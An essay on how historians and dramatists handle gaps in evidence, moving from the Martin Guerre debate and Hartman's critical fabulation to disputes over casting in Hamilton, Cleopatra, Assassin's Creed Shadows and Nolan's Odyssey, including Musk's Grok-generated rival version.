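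Bertrande's family married her as a child to Martin Guerre, who was hardly older. For about eight years the couple could not consummate the marriage, and people blamed a spell. Then they had a son, and soon afterwards Martin left without a word. Eight years later a man named Arnaud du Tilh arrived and said he was Martin. Bertrande lived with him as his wife for more than three years and had two children by him. After Arnaud quarrelled with Martin's uncle Pierre over the family property, Pierre took him to court as an impostor, with Bertrande as the plaintiff. In 1560 the high court in Toulouse was close to deciding in Arnaud's favour when the real Martin walked in on a wooden leg. Arnaud confessed on the morning of his execution.

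The full testimony is lost. Historians rely mainly on an account by one of the judges, Jean de Coras, and a shorter one by Guillaume Le Sueur, a law clerk. Coras presented Bertrande as an innocent woman whom a clever man had deceived, and most later writers agreed.

Natalie Zemon Davis wrote *The Return of Martin Guerre* (1983) after helping to make a film of the story, because she was troubled that the film left no room for a historian's "perhapses" and "may-have-beens". In Davis's account, Bertrande may have been unsure at first, but by the time she took Arnaud into her bed "she must have realized the difference". She accepted him anyway, because an abandoned wife could not remarry, and with him she regained her standing in the village and had a husband she could live with in affection. Davis suggested that the new Protestant ideas about marriage may have helped the couple to justify themselves.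 When Pierre forced Bertrande to sue, she went along with the case while hoping to lose it, but took care to be safe if she won.

Davis told her readers that the book was "in part my invention", though "held tightly in check by the voices of the past". Kirkus Reviews (1983) found her view of Bertrande obvious but concluded that the book was not history in a strict sense because of its "educated guessing".

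Robert Finlay's "The Refashioning of Martin Guerre" (*American Historical Review*, 1988) argued that the historical sources had not constrained Davis's account at all. The court heard 180 witnesses, and apparently none of them suggested that Bertrande was Arnaud's accomplice. Nor would she necessarily have recognised an impostor in bed, since she and Martin could have had intercourse for only a few months before he left, and she could put any difference down to his years away as a soldier. Finlay also found the double game Davis described far too complicated, because Bertrande could have saved her lover just by refusing to sue him.

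Finlay was equally unimpressed by the historical background. Davis had shown that peasant women often had to manoeuvre for advantage in a world that men ran, and he did not need to dispute this. He objected that she had imposed a general view of such women on one of them. The evidence for Protestantism was even weaker. Soldiers and local converts smashed the altar of the church at Artigat, but not until eight years after Arnaud's death, and the papers that show the Rols family as Protestants date from the following century.

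Davis's reply, Davis (1988), in *On the Lame*, came out in the same issue. Her case for collusion, she wrote, had never rested on the bed alone. She set out four pieces of evidence, all from the legal sources. They are worth taking one at a time, because each has to pass the same test. Evidence favours one account over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second, and the size of the advantage is

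P(evidence | Bertrande knew) / P(evidence | Arnaud deceived her)

If the ratio is close to one, the evidence fits both accounts and should change nobody's mind, however well it fits the favourite.

| Evidence | Why it suggests that she knew | How it could fit a deceived wife |
|---|---|---|
| Arnaud greeted villagers by name and reminded them of things they had done together | Someone in the family must have coached him | Two friends of Martin had briefed him, and Bertrande may have told him more without suspecting anything |
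| He was shorter and stockier than Martin, with smaller feet | She had slept beside Martin for nine or ten years | Martin's sisters and uncle accepted the same body |
| She defended him for months, then accused him within a day, with no new proof | She had known all along, and only her circumstances changed | She still believed in him, but her family was threatening to throw her out |
| Their separate accounts of intimate moments matched perfectly | They had agreed on what to say | In three years of marriage she could have told him all of it in good faith |

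Davis thought the matching testimony was among her strongest evidence, and said she could not see how to explain it without a prior agreement. But Finlay had already noted that Arnaud kept drawing information out of Bertrande while they lived together. If she believed he was her husband, she had good reason to reminisce with him and no reason to set him a trap in court, so the ratio for this evidence is not far above one. The difference between the two men's bodies is better evidence. Coras supposed that people thought Martin had filled out with age, but age doesn't make a young man noticeably shorter, and a wife had more occasion to notice than a sister did.

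The documents contradicted Finlay on one important point. He had written that the question of Bertrande's complicity "never arose at the time", but Davis quoted a passage in which Coras considers it at length. Coras wrote that for three years people had given her reasons to doubt the man, and that in the way she fought them "one seems manifestly to uncover her guilt". He still decided in her favour. The real Martin also raised the question in Le Sueur's version, telling Bertrande in court that a wife must know her husband better than anyone does, and that he had to presume she had acted out of desire. Finlay had read Martin's words as a rebuke for carelessness. Le Sueur also described the first meeting, at an inn, where Bertrande drew back from the stranger until he mentioned the white hose Martin had left in a chest on the day he went away.

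Davis therefore showed that collusion is a serious possibility, and perhaps the likelier one, but not that it happened. She had weaker evidence for what Bertrande felt than for what Bertrande knew. The couple lived peacefully, and when the man came back from prison, Bertrande washed his feet and gave him a clean shirt. This fits a woman in love, but it also fits a dutiful wife who believes the man is her husband.

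Both historians accepted that documents take priority over conjecture. Finlay wrote that speculation must give way to "the sovereignty of the sources, the tribunal of the documents", and Davis replied that she only wished he had obeyed them more closely. They differed over what a document can be evidence of. Finlay wanted explicit statements, while Davis also drew conclusions from how people behaved and how Coras structured his book. When Coras added crimes such as abduction and sacrilege to those in the official judgment, she took it as a sign that he was uneasy about the death sentence. This can be a legitimate inference, since writers do reveal feelings they don't state. But Davis also thought that Coras's text contained a guilty Bertrande beneath the innocent one, and Finlay objected that no quotation could ever prove or disprove this. If a judge's statement that a woman was innocent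 can count as a sign that he suspected her, then no text can count against the theory, which is also the problem with Febvre's argument about the drunkard.

Davis tested a rival conjecture more strictly. A seminar at the University of Iowa had proposed that everyone who mattered in Artigat knew about the imposture from the start. She replied that the witnesses were so bitterly divided that at least one would surely have accused the others of collusion. The lack of any such accusation is good evidence against the conjecture, because a secret shared by a whole village is hard to keep through a long trial. It counts much less against her own theory, which requires only two people to keep the secret.

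The remaining issue was how openly Davis had acknowledged her guesses. She admitted that she had told the imposture as a story and put the evidence in the notes, few of which explicitly weigh it. She did this partly so that the villagers of Artigat, as well as specialists, could read the book, and she accepted that it had drawbacks. A reader who skips the notes will find guesses such as "must have realized" stated as confidently as documented facts.

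Ginzburg was more generous. In "Proofs and Possibilities", a postscript to the Italian edition later included in his *Threads and Traces*, he praised Davis for combining what she could prove with what was possible, and for marking the difference with words like "perhaps". He contrasted historians with judges, who have to acquit when in doubt, which ends the inquiry. For a historian, doubt is a reason to find out what people in that place and position could do, and so to narrow the possibilities. Davis did this thoroughly, using marriage contracts, wills, land sales and court records from the surrounding district. Such research can rule out some options, but it couldn't show which of the remaining ones Bertrande chose.

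### What one odd case can prove

Another question is why anyone should care about Menocchio and Bertrande. The historian J. H. Elliott thought something was amiss when Martin Guerre threatened to become better known than Martin Luther, a remark Keith Thomas cited with approval. The man who impersonated Guerre in Artigat affected only a few families, while Luther changed the lives of millions.

The usual defence comes from microhistory, the close study of a single person, village or event. Its Italian founders spoke of the "exceptional normal" or "normal exception", a phrase from Edoardo Grendi's 1977 article about microanalysis and social history. Trivellato (2026), in *“The Normal Exception” (A)*, remarks that people cite the article more often than they read it, and that Grendi used the phrase only in passing. An English translation of Grendi's article, *“The Normal Exception” (B)*, appeared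 in 2026.

Grendi thought that a very unusual document may be revealing because it records something ordinary. Most poor people in the past left no writing. They entered the records when they paid a tax, got married or got into trouble with the law, and for taxes and marriages the clerk wrote down the same formula for everyone. Occasionally a trial went on long enough for someone to describe a normal day. In 1979 Ginzburg and his colleague Carlo Poni distinguished two meanings of this idea. In the first, the behaviour was common and only looks exceptional because officials seldom recorded it, as with many petty offences. In the second, the case really is rare, but it reveals more than a thousand routine documents because those leave out or distort the lives of ordinary people.

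It is easy to see how someone could abuse this. If an odd case may stand for a hidden majority, then anyone with one odd case can claim a majority. The arithmetic shows what is missing from such a claim:

actual cases ≈ recorded cases / chance that a case leaves a record

Suppose that historians know of three women who passed as men in some army. If half of all such women left a record, there were about six of them. If one in a thousand did, there were about 3,000. The three cases show that women did this, but estimating how many did requires a separate argument about how likely they were to be recorded. A historian who favors the larger number would need to show that very few were, for instance because the army had no medical examinations and the known women were discovered only through wounds or pension claims.

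Ginzburg made a more modest claim for Menocchio. He called Menocchio a limiting case and thought that such a case could be representative in two ways. It helps to show what was usual by contrast, since the neighbours whom the inquisitors questioned were plainly less daring. It also shows what was possible for a village miller who could read. John Blanke, the Black trumpeter at the Tudor court, is useful in a similar way. Few men at that court looked like him, but the wage book shows him drawing his pay like any other royal employee, so we know that a Black man could hold a paid post there.

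The same historians insisted on showing the gaps in their evidence. In *Microhistory*, Ginzburg (1993) recalled that when he wrote about the miller Menocchio, he decided to make the obstacles to his research, including Menocchio's silences, part of the story.

### The scene that Hartman would not write

A clerk took down Menocchio's words, but the girl in Saidiya Hartman's *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) left almost no record. In June 1792 a London court tried John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, for the murder of two African girls on board. Two crew members testified about the first girl, and the ship's surgeon said Kimber had flogged her severely for several days. The second girl came up in only a few lines of cross-examination. The lawyer asked whether there had been a girl named Venus, and the surgeon said there had. According to another passage, she "too had the pox". The jury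 acquitted Kimber on both charges.

Hartman had written two sentences about Venus in an earlier book, *Lose Your Mother*. In the essay, she described the scene she had wanted to write instead, in which the two girls were friends. One held the other as she died, whispered to her and wished her a good return home. A sailor noticed them and later said that they were friends. Hartman gave up the idea because "I feared what I might invent, and it would have been a romance". She came to think she had wanted to console herself. A slave ship gave captives no chance to mourn, and a tender scene would have made the hold seem more bearable to readers than it was for the girls.

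Hartman calls her method critical fabulation. In narrative theory, a *fabula* is the bare series of events from which a story is made. Hartman rearranges the events found in the archive and tells them from conflicting points of view, so that the official version no longer seems the only one. She uses the subjunctive, the grammatical mood of doubts and wishes, to say what might have happened. She also makes restraint a rule, defining it as "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure".

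One objection to this approach is that it lets historians write fiction while keeping the authority of history. Finlay had already asked what would distinguish history from fiction if a scholar could use intuition to get past the documents, and Davis had far more documents than Hartman did. Hartman also raised an ethical objection to her own work. She wrote that by looking for a lesson in the girl's life, she was placing yet another demand on someone who had no say.

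Hartman first considers who wrote the documents. Nearly everything about the *Recovery* comes from ships' officers, lawyers and merchants, who recorded captives as goods or as evidence. She knew of no surviving autobiography by a woman who had crossed the Atlantic as a captive. A historian who repeats only what such records contain will repeat their omissions. If Venus had a friend, almost certainly nobody on the ship would have written it down, so the lack of a record is no evidence that she didn't have one.

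This is a strong reply to anyone who would conclude that the girls were alone, but it is not evidence that they were friends, and Hartman did not pretend it was. The friendship is possible but unrecorded. She introduced it with "if I could have" and then explained why she would not assert it. A friendship between the girls would be an invention about the past, but a sailor who says he saw it is invented evidence, and a reader who believed in him would be misled about how anyone could know. Hartman saw this too, and included "to fabricate a witness" in her list of temptations.

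Her restraint is harder to keep up in a longer work. In *Intimate History, Radical Narrative*, Hartman describes the style of her later book *Wayward Lives, Beautiful Experiments* as close narration, in which the narrator's voice blends with the voices of the book's subjects, young Black women in American cities around 1900. Notes at the back give the sources, but someone reading a chapter without them can't always tell which thoughts a woman recorded and which Hartman imagined for her. Davis had accepted the same drawback when she moved her evidence into the notes.

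Critical fabulation has also spread well beyond Hartman's essay. *Narrativism, critical fabulation, and the ethics of history writing* (Rijks, 2024) opens with a gallery named after the practice at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, which showed photographs, contemporary art and video until the winter of 2023. Pictures make the problem worse because they have no subjunctive to mark a scene as imagined. A painting of one girl holding another shows two friends, and only a caption or some visible convention can indicate that the scene is a wish.

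### Rules for a picture or a story

These disputes did not end in agreement, but they did produce rules that a picture or story can follow:

1. Call a detail impossible only if a particular fact contradicts it. A general belief that people did not think that way is grounds for suspicion and no more.
2. Date ideas, words and reasons as carefully as tools and clothes.
3. Mark conjecture where the audience will meet it. A note at the back is better than nothing, but many people will never see it.
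4. Use the context to narrow the choices. To settle on one of them, look for evidence about the person concerned, and check whether it fits the rival version just as well.
5. Let documents overrule conjecture, but ask who wrote them and what that writer had no reason to record.
6. Treat a single case as proof that something happened, and argue separately for how common it was.
7. Never invent a witness, a letter or any other piece of evidence to support an invented scene.
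8. If nothing supports one answer over another, leave the gap open.

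## Casting in historical drama and games

Historians can leave gaps in the record open, but a director has to cast an actor, who has a particular face, age and skin colour whether or not any document describes the character's. Directors have handled this in several ways, which differ in how the audience is meant to interpret the actor's appearance.

### Colour-blind, race-conscious and recovery casting

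In colour-blind casting, the director picks whoever plays the part best and expects the audience to ignore the actor's race. Joseph Papp's New York Shakespeare Festival helped make this common in American theatre from the 1950s on. A director who casts a Black actor as Henry V on this basis isn't claiming that the real king was Black.

Race-conscious casting gives the actor's race a meaning. In the musical *Hamilton* (2015), Black and Latino actors play Washington, Jefferson and Hamilton, while a white actor usually plays George III. Its writer, Lin-Manuel Miranda, described it as a story about America then, told by America now. The audience has to notice the actors' race to get the point, but isn't meant to conclude that Washington was Black.

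Recovery casting makes a claim about the past. A director who casts a Black actor as a trumpeter at Henry VIII's court, because John Blanke played there, is saying that the court had a Black trumpeter. Recovery casting is therefore the only one of these three practices that can be historically wrong about a character's race.

The best-known attack on colour-blind casting came from August Wilson, the Black playwright who wrote *Fences*. He called it "an aberrant idea" in *The Ground on Which I Stand*, a speech to a theatre conference at Princeton in June 1996. His example was an all-Black production of Arthur Miller's *Death of a Salesman*. He argued that the play investigates the human condition through the details of white American life, so Black actors who perform it have to set aside their own history. Meanwhile, the money for such productions was not going to plays by Black writers. Of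 the 66 theatres in the main association of American non-profit companies, Wilson counted only one as Black.

Robert Brustein, a critic who ran the American Repertory Theatre in Massachusetts, called this separatism, and the two men debated it at New York's Town Hall in January 1997. Brustein thought that great plays are about what people have in common. A practical objection was that a Black actor who waited for a Black theatre to stage *King Lear* might wait a whole career. Miller's 1983 production of *Death of a Salesman* in Beijing suggests another reply, because he persuaded the Chinese cast not to wear the wigs and pale make-up they would normally have used to play Westerners. These are good replies to Wilson's claim about the play, but they don't answer his argument about money, because a company can cast every classic without regard to race and still stage nothing by a Black writer.

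The historian Lyra Monteiro similarly complained in *The Public Historian* in 2016 that *Hamilton* has no Black characters of any substance. About a tenth of New York City's people in the 1790 census were Black, and most of them were enslaved. Race-conscious casting can therefore put many Black performers on stage and still leave Black people out of the story.

### A Roman officer and an Egyptian queen

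In July 2017 Paul Joseph Watson, an editor at the conspiracy website Infowars, mocked a BBC schools cartoon about Roman Britain in which the father, a senior soldier, had dark brown skin. Mary Beard, a classicist at Cambridge, replied that the cartoon was "pretty accurate", because there is firm evidence of ethnic diversity in the province. She pointed to Quintus Lollius Urbicus, who came from what is now Algeria and governed Britain around AD 140.

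Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, attacked Beard for this. He argued that North Africans were mostly light-skinned, and that if sub-Saharan Africans had been a normal part of the population, their genes would show up in Britain today. He was talking about what was typical, not the possibility Beard was defending.

Taleb's genetic argument is evidence against a large African population in Roman Britain, but not against a small one. Suppose one person in a hundred there came from south of the Sahara, and these people had as many descendants as anyone else. If later migrants supplied three quarters of the population's ancestry, about 0.25 percent of it would come from those Africans, in short fragments scattered among millions of people. Geneticists could easily miss it. If the original share had been 20 percent, 5 percent would remain, and geneticists would have found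 it long ago.

His point about North Africans is better. Urbicus came from Africa and held high command in Britain, so such men were rare but real. No source gives his skin colour, so the cartoon father's appearance is possible but unrecorded. The cartoon made matters worse by showing only one Roman family, which a child will probably take for an ordinary one even if the narrator never says so. The BBC could have avoided giving that impression by showing the same officer among several families.

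*Queen Cleopatra*, released by Netflix in May 2023, made a stronger claim with less evidence. Adele James, a British actress of mixed heritage, played the queen in dramatised scenes between interviews with scholars. In the trailer, one of the scholars recalled her grandmother telling her that Cleopatra was Black, no matter what she was told at school. Egypt's antiquities ministry replied that Cleopatra had "white skin and Hellenistic characteristics", and an Egyptian lawyer asked prosecutors to block Netflix.

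Cleopatra came from the Ptolemies, a Macedonian Greek dynasty that often married its own relatives. Historians don't know for certain who her father's mother was, so a quarter of her ancestry is uncertain, and they have doubts about who her own mother was too. The historian Duane Roller (2010) suggested in *Cleopatra* that she was perhaps a quarter Egyptian. Egyptian ancestry would not make her Black in the modern sense, and nothing in the record points to ancestry from further south. The ministry was also too confident, since no ancient author describes her skin colour. Some African ancestry is possible but unrecorded, and the appearance Netflix gave her is much less likely than a Mediterranean one.

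James could have played Cleopatra on stage without anyone needing to settle this question. But a documentary encourages viewers to treat what they see as a historical finding, and the trailer had presented the casting as a claim about the real Cleopatra.

### Medieval Bohemia, twice

*Kingdom Come: Deliverance* (2018), a game by the Czech company Warhorse Studios, is set in the Bohemian countryside in 1403. Its makers advertised its realism, and almost everyone in it is white. When critics objected, its director, Daniel Vávra, insisted that there had been no Black people in medieval Bohemia.

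That is much harder to establish than anything the game needed. Suppose that twenty of Bohemia's roughly two and a half million inhabitants at the time were Black. A random group of 500 villagers would then have about a 0.4 percent chance of including one of them. So the game's villages were plausible even if Vávra was wrong about the country. His critics had a stronger point when they said that medieval Europeans knew of Black people, as the thirteenth-century statue of Saint Maurice in Magdeburg Cathedral shows. But a statue may be evidence that its sculptor had an idea of what an African looked like without being evidence that any Africans lived nearby.

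The sequel came out in February 2025. It is set in the same year as the first game but moves to Kuttenberg, now Kutná Hora, a rich silver-mining town. It also adds a Black character, Musa, a learned traveller from Mali who is in the camp of Sigismund, the king of Hungary. This time the complaints came from people who thought Warhorse had given in to political pressure.

The two games are consistent with each other, because a king's camp drew envoys, physicians and adventurers from far away. The chance of meeting an African there was higher than in a village, though still low. Musa is possible, although there seems to be no record of anyone from Mali in Bohemia. He would have been slightly easier to defend as an Ethiopian, since Ethiopian envoys had reached Venice in 1402. Warhorse also made the people around him surprised to see him. Showing a crowd of Malians in Kuttenberg whom nobody found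 remarkable would have departed much further from the evidence.

### Yasuke

Musa is fictional, but Yasuke, the Black hero of *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, was a real man. The French company Ubisoft released the game in March 2025. Yasuke came to Japan in 1579 with the Jesuit Alessandro Valignano and met Oda Nobunaga, the country's most powerful warlord, in 1581. According to Jesuit letters, Nobunaga had Yasuke's skin scrubbed to see whether the colour would come off.

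The dispute is about whether he was a samurai. The evidence is short enough to list:

- Ōta Gyūichi's chronicle of Nobunaga describes a Black man of 26 or 27 with the strength of ten men. One version of the text adds that Nobunaga gave him a stipend, a house and a short sword, and sometimes had him carry his weapons.
- Matsudaira Ietada, a samurai who saw Yasuke in 1582, noted in his diary that he was very tall, that the missionaries had presented him to Nobunaga, and that Nobunaga paid him a stipend.
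- A Jesuit wrote in 1581 that people in Kyoto thought Nobunaga might make him a lord.
- The Jesuit Luís Fróis reported that when a general betrayed Nobunaga in June 1582, Yasuke went to the house of Nobunaga's son and fought there for some time before giving up his sword. The general spared him, calling him an animal who knew nothing. After that, the record stops.

No source from the time calls Yasuke a samurai. The Japanese historian Yū Hirayama argued in 2024 that he was one, because the stipend, house and sword show that Nobunaga took him on as a retainer. Yūichi Goza, another historian of the period, was more doubtful because the fullest description appears in only one version of the chronicle and a copyist may have added it. The diary is independent evidence for the stipend, but not for the house or the sword.

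People disagree about whether Yasuke was a samurai partly because they define the word differently. In 1581 the division between warriors and everyone else was still loose, and the government made it strict only in the following decade. Yasuke probably was a samurai if the word means a retainer who carried a sword and fought for a lord, but he was not one if it means a member of a hereditary warrior family or a commander of troops. Under either definition, a Black man in Nobunaga's service is rare but real. The game's version of Yasuke, who kills armoured men across central Japan, is fictional, as are the other heroes of the series.

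Some Japanese players had a different objection, which did not depend on the evidence about Yasuke. Fans had asked for years for an *Assassin's Creed* set in Japan, and when it came, one of its two heroes was a foreigner. Earlier games had mostly given the lead to an invented local, such as an Italian in Florence or an Egyptian under the Ptolemies. Ubisoft could reply that the other hero, Naoe, is a Japanese woman, and that outsiders are useful in a story because other characters have to explain the place to them.

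A hero is also a poor guide to what was common, because dramatists choose people to whom something unusual happened. Audiences know this and don't assume the hero is typical. The people in the background, however, show what kind of place it was. A game in which Yasuke walks through a Kyoto full of Japanese people gives a fair idea of the city in 1581. A game that left him out but made a tenth of the crowd African would be less accurate.

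### Nolan's *Odyssey* and Musk's

The biggest argument about historical accuracy in 2026 centred on Helen of Troy, a mythical character who left no traces. She is a daughter of Zeus and, in the usual version of the myth, hatched from an egg.

Christopher Nolan's film of Homer's *Odyssey* drew complaints about its costumes and accents when the first trailer came out in late 2025. Rumours then spread that Lupita Nyong'o, who is Black, would play Helen. Elon Musk, who owns X and the chatbot Grok, wrote that Nolan "has lost his integrity", The Washington Times (2026) reported. In May a profile in Time confirmed that Nyong'o would play both Helen and her sister Clytemnestra. Musk then called Nolan an "anti-White racist", and the commentator Matt Walsh called him a coward who feared being called a racist if he cast a white woman, according to Quillette's *Homeric Heresies* (2026). Nyong'o told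 Elle that "this is a mythological story" and that the cast was "representative of the world" (quoted in The A.V. Club).

Much of this argument took place before the film opened on 17 July. Critics attacked Nolan for casting Elliot Page, a trans man, as Achilles, but Page actually plays a soldier named Sinon, who speaks one line and dies within the first minute, though he returns as a ghost. Nyong'o has "barely five lines", according to Tales of Times Forgotten's *An Ancient Historian’s Breakdown of Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’* (2026), a long review by a blogger with a degree in ancient history. The film had taken $1.79 billion by late October.

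Four days after the film opened, Musk promised a rival, according to *Tell Us, O Muse, of Elon Musk's Racist AI Version* (Lee, 2026). He wrote that before the end of the year Grok Imagine, his company's image and video generator, would make a full-length *Odyssey* that was "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". With the promise, he shared a three-minute clip that an X user had generated, Variety India reported. Salon noted that the clip showed Odysseus talking to Calypso, the nymph who keeps him on her island.

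The first episode appeared in October and lasted seven minutes. The announcement did not give the number of episodes to come. Dev Walker, a director who specialises in AI, made the episode with Wonder Studios, a company founded in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) collected the reactions for Fortune in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*. Viewers complained of plastic-looking characters and of hard cuts that showed where one prompt ended and the next began. One asked why everyone was speaking English if the film was historically correct. Others thought it was a good step for AI video. TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan* called it a spectacular failure and traced the project to Musk's complaints about Nyong'o and Page.

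The faults in the picture are weak evidence of whether the project could succeed, because video generators are improving quickly. But the two halves of the promise conflict.

### What an accurate *Odyssey* would be

Homer was not historically accurate. Greece in the Late Bronze Age, when the Trojan War is supposed to have happened, had powerful kings whose scribes kept records on clay tablets. Homer's kings rule small territories and have no scribes, and the poems never mention the Hittites, the great power in what is now Turkey. Tales of Times Forgotten points out that warriors in the *Iliad* ride to battle in chariots and then get down to fight. The poet knew that people had once fought with chariots but apparently didn't know how. One hero wears solid gold armour, which would have been heavy, soft and extremely expensive.

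A film that corrected all this would be less true to Homer. University at Buffalo's *Nolan's Odyssey is not historically accurate, but neither was Homer's* points out that there is no archaeological proof that Greeks destroyed Troy, so the film might have to drop the war as well. Archaeology also can't show what a Cyclops wore, because the creature is mythical.

An adaptation could instead aim for accuracy to Homer's own time. The Spectator Australia's *Would Grok's Odyssey be better than Nolan's?* (2026) concluded that the only historically accurate version would be a man in eighth-century dress reciting all of the poem's roughly 12,000 lines in ancient Greek to a stringed instrument. The recital would take between sixteen and eighteen hours. It would accurately depict a performance of the poem, but the audience would still have to imagine what Helen looked like.

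This leaves the text as the standard of accuracy, which is what many critics of the casting seem to have wanted. Homer calls Helen *leukōlenos*, "white-armed", but he also describes Odysseus as turning "dark-skinned" again when Athena restores his looks, and gives the herald Eurybates dark skin and woolly hair. English readers may not have noticed, because nearly all translators have distorted these terms, according to Bloch's *Racism and the Odyssey* (2023). The words don't show that Odysseus was Black in the modern sense, since Greeks used similar ones for tanned or olive-skinned people. Still, if Nolan's Helen has to match "white-armed", his Odysseus should have to match "dark-skinned", and Matt Damon is too pale for that.

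Ancient pictures don't settle the question either. Home of Homer (2026), a blog critical of the casting, notes that Greek vase painters gave Helen light skin. But painters in the older black-figure style made women white and men black to tell them apart, so the white paint on those vases is no more evidence of Helen's complexion than the black paint is of her husband's.

None of the four grades applies to Helen herself, because she belongs to no group that anyone could count and no facts about her exist apart from how poets and painters have portrayed her. A critic can accurately say that Greeks probably pictured her as fair, but this is a claim about the Greeks, and a film-maker may follow their image of her or depart from it.

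### The best arguments on each side

The phrase "white-armed" is relevant, although defenders of the casting often dismiss it as a stock phrase that poets used to fill out a line. The archaeological essay *Replaying Homer: Notes on Christopher Nolan's Odyssey* takes much the same view, that the phrase stood for beauty and did not describe Helen. Thia Politeia's *Nolan, Homer, and the Aesthetic of Whiteness* (2026) has a good answer. The phrase belonged above all to the goddess Hera, so a poet who used it for a mortal woman was likening her beauty to a goddess's. A stock phrase can reveal an ideal because everybody used it. But pale arms also suggested a woman rich enough to stay indoors, so the ideal concerned rank and sex at least as much as ancestry.

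Critics also complained of a double standard, and several defenders of the casting agreed. Quillette's article supports a Black Helen but admits that Hollywood would not now cast a white actor as Mulan, the legendary Chinese warrior. Andrade, who also defends the casting in *The Odyssey of Helen’s skin colour*, thinks that people who demand a racial match for minority characters can't dismiss the same demand as nitpicking when conservatives make it. August Wilson's speech suggests one reason to treat the cases differently, which is that giving another part to a group that already has most of the parts and theatres does more harm than giving one to somebody else. This argument is about fairness to actors and doesn't make one casting more accurate than the other.

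The strongest objection came from Greeks. The cast was supposed to represent the world, but according to Greek Reporter's *Christopher Nolan's Odyssey* (2026), the writer Chris Cotonou complained in The Guardian that it left out the country the story came from. Townhall (2026) quoted an open letter in the newspaper Greek City Times, written in the name of Greeks as "a living people". The finished film did include two actors of Greek heritage. One of them plays a captured townsman who speaks Modern Greek, and Odysseus, who speaks American English, needs an interpreter to understand him. Tales of Times Forgotten, which defends Nyong'o's casting, calls this scene troubling because it makes modern Greeks look like foreigners to their own ancestors. Replacing Nyong'o with a blonde actress from California would not have answered these objections, because they don't depend on Helen's colour.

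The defenders' strongest point is that the *Odyssey* has always changed with its audience. The classicist Emily Hauser told Crow (2026), in *The Odyssey*, a feature for Den of Geek, that Homer's version was also made for a particular audience and moment. In *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey*, a panel that Migdol and Suaya (2026) published for the Getty, the mythologist John Bucher said that ancient bards had no canon to be faithful to. Nolan used a version of this argument to defend his costumes. In remarks quoted in CinemaBlend's *Christopher Nolan Invokes Interstellar While Addressing Critiques Of The Odyssey*, he said that the oldest pictures of Homer's characters show them as people of Homer's own time. This tradition is a good reason to let film-makers change things, but it doesn't show that any given change is a good one.

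The commentator Matt Yglesias, as Quillette recounts, argued that if the Greek myths are the common heritage of everyone who belongs to Western civilisation, then a Black American has as much claim to Helen as a white one. He considered this a conservative idea, since it treats the old canon as worth sharing. It is a strong reply to Musk, but less comfortable for Greeks, who may feel excluded from the inheritance of their own stories. Cosmos Philly's *Who Gets to Reimagine Homer?*, written for Greek Americans, gives weight to both points. It rejects the idea that Helen must match one racial image, but argues that anyone who borrows from Homer should try to understand the world he came from.

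Defenders could also ask why critics singled out skin colour. The main actors in *Troy*, the 2004 film of the *Iliad*, had mostly British or Germanic ancestry, and Disgruntled Haradrim, in *Who’s Afraid of a Black Helen of Troy?* (2026), recalls no comparable protest about their ethnicity. That is good evidence that many critics cared about something other than Greek history, but it doesn't make them wrong about the text.

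Some defenders went further and presented the casting as restoring a diversity that the ancient world really had. Ms. Magazine's *Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’ Reclaims the Diversity of the Ancient World* (2026) noted that Homer's gods visit the Ethiopians and found ancient precedent for a Helen who looks like Nyong'o. Homer's Ethiopians show that Greek audiences could imagine and admire Black people, but they are not evidence of what a queen of Sparta looked like. Andrade warned against this kind of defence because the casting does not need support from ancient demography, and relying on a claim that critics can refute makes it look weaker.

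Some supporters of diverse casting also criticized the film. The Homer scholar Joel Christensen, quoted in *Replaying Homer*, called it conservative because its "women of color" merely "get to be married to white men". Tales of Times Forgotten called it "almost a little exploitative" that Nolan had cast Black and trans actors as famous characters but given them so little screen time. Like Wilson's, both complaints concern what the actors got to do and whose story it was.

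### Whether a generated figure can be cast

Everyone in this dispute could tell Nyong'o from the character of Helen. The philosopher Kendall Walton explained how people make this distinction in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), which compares works of art to the props in children's games. If the children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump behind a bush counts as a hiding bear, but the stump's roots are not part of the bear. An actor is a prop of this kind, and conventions determine which of the actor's features belong to the character. Walton called some questions "silly" because they ignore these conventions. One example is asking why everyone in Leonardo's *Last Supper* sits on the same side of the table. By the same reasoning, it is silly to ask why the king's brother is Black in a colour-blind production.

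The convention is weaker on screen. According to Quillette's article, a Black Marie Antoinette is acceptable in the theatre but jarring in a film that aims at even minimal accuracy. A painted forest on a stage constantly reminds people that they are watching a performance, whereas real ships and weather in a film encourage them to believe what they see. Even so, the camera records a real actor. Walton argued in "Transparent Pictures" (1984) that we really do see people through photographs of them, so viewers of Nolan's film see Nyong'o and imagine that they are seeing Helen.

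When software generates Helen, no actress like Nyong'o plays her, so her colour can only be the character's. The usual reasons for a mismatch disappear too. A director has to choose among available people who can act and will help sell tickets, while a generator can produce any face at no extra cost. The fairness argument is also much weaker, since a generated figure has no wages or career. Yglesias's point about belonging still applies, because a Black viewer may care who appears in the pictures.

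By this reasoning, the defence of a colour-blind *Henry V* does not apply to Gemini's images of Black and Asian German soldiers. No actors were playing the soldiers, so viewers had no reason to think the soldiers looked different from the figures in the images.

But artists have long used similar conventions in pictures, which need no actors. A Roman mosaic from Perge, in what is now Turkey, shows Agamemnon and Odysseus at the sacrifice of Iphigenia in Roman armour, from a thousand years after their time. Greek artists also dressed Homer's heroes in the clothes of their own day. This works because the style and subject make the convention clear. A generated picture could do the same if it looked like a mosaic, a comic or a stage set, or if a caption called it a reimagining. Race-conscious casting may transfer best, since a picture of Washington as a Black man in the style of a *Hamilton*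 poster makes its purpose obvious.

In *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, Yasuke is a computer model voiced by an actor. Games in the series open with a notice that they are fiction inspired by historical events and characters. The notice didn't prevent the dispute over Yasuke, but Ubisoft could fairly point to it when anyone mistook the sword fights for history.

A company could try to supply the actor that a generated character lacks. In 2025 the creators of Tilly Norwood, a generated young woman, promoted her as an actress who could play many roles. If audiences came to know her face, they could distinguish it from Helen's, as they do with Nyong'o's. The American actors' union rejected the idea, saying that Norwood was a character made by a computer program and not an actor.

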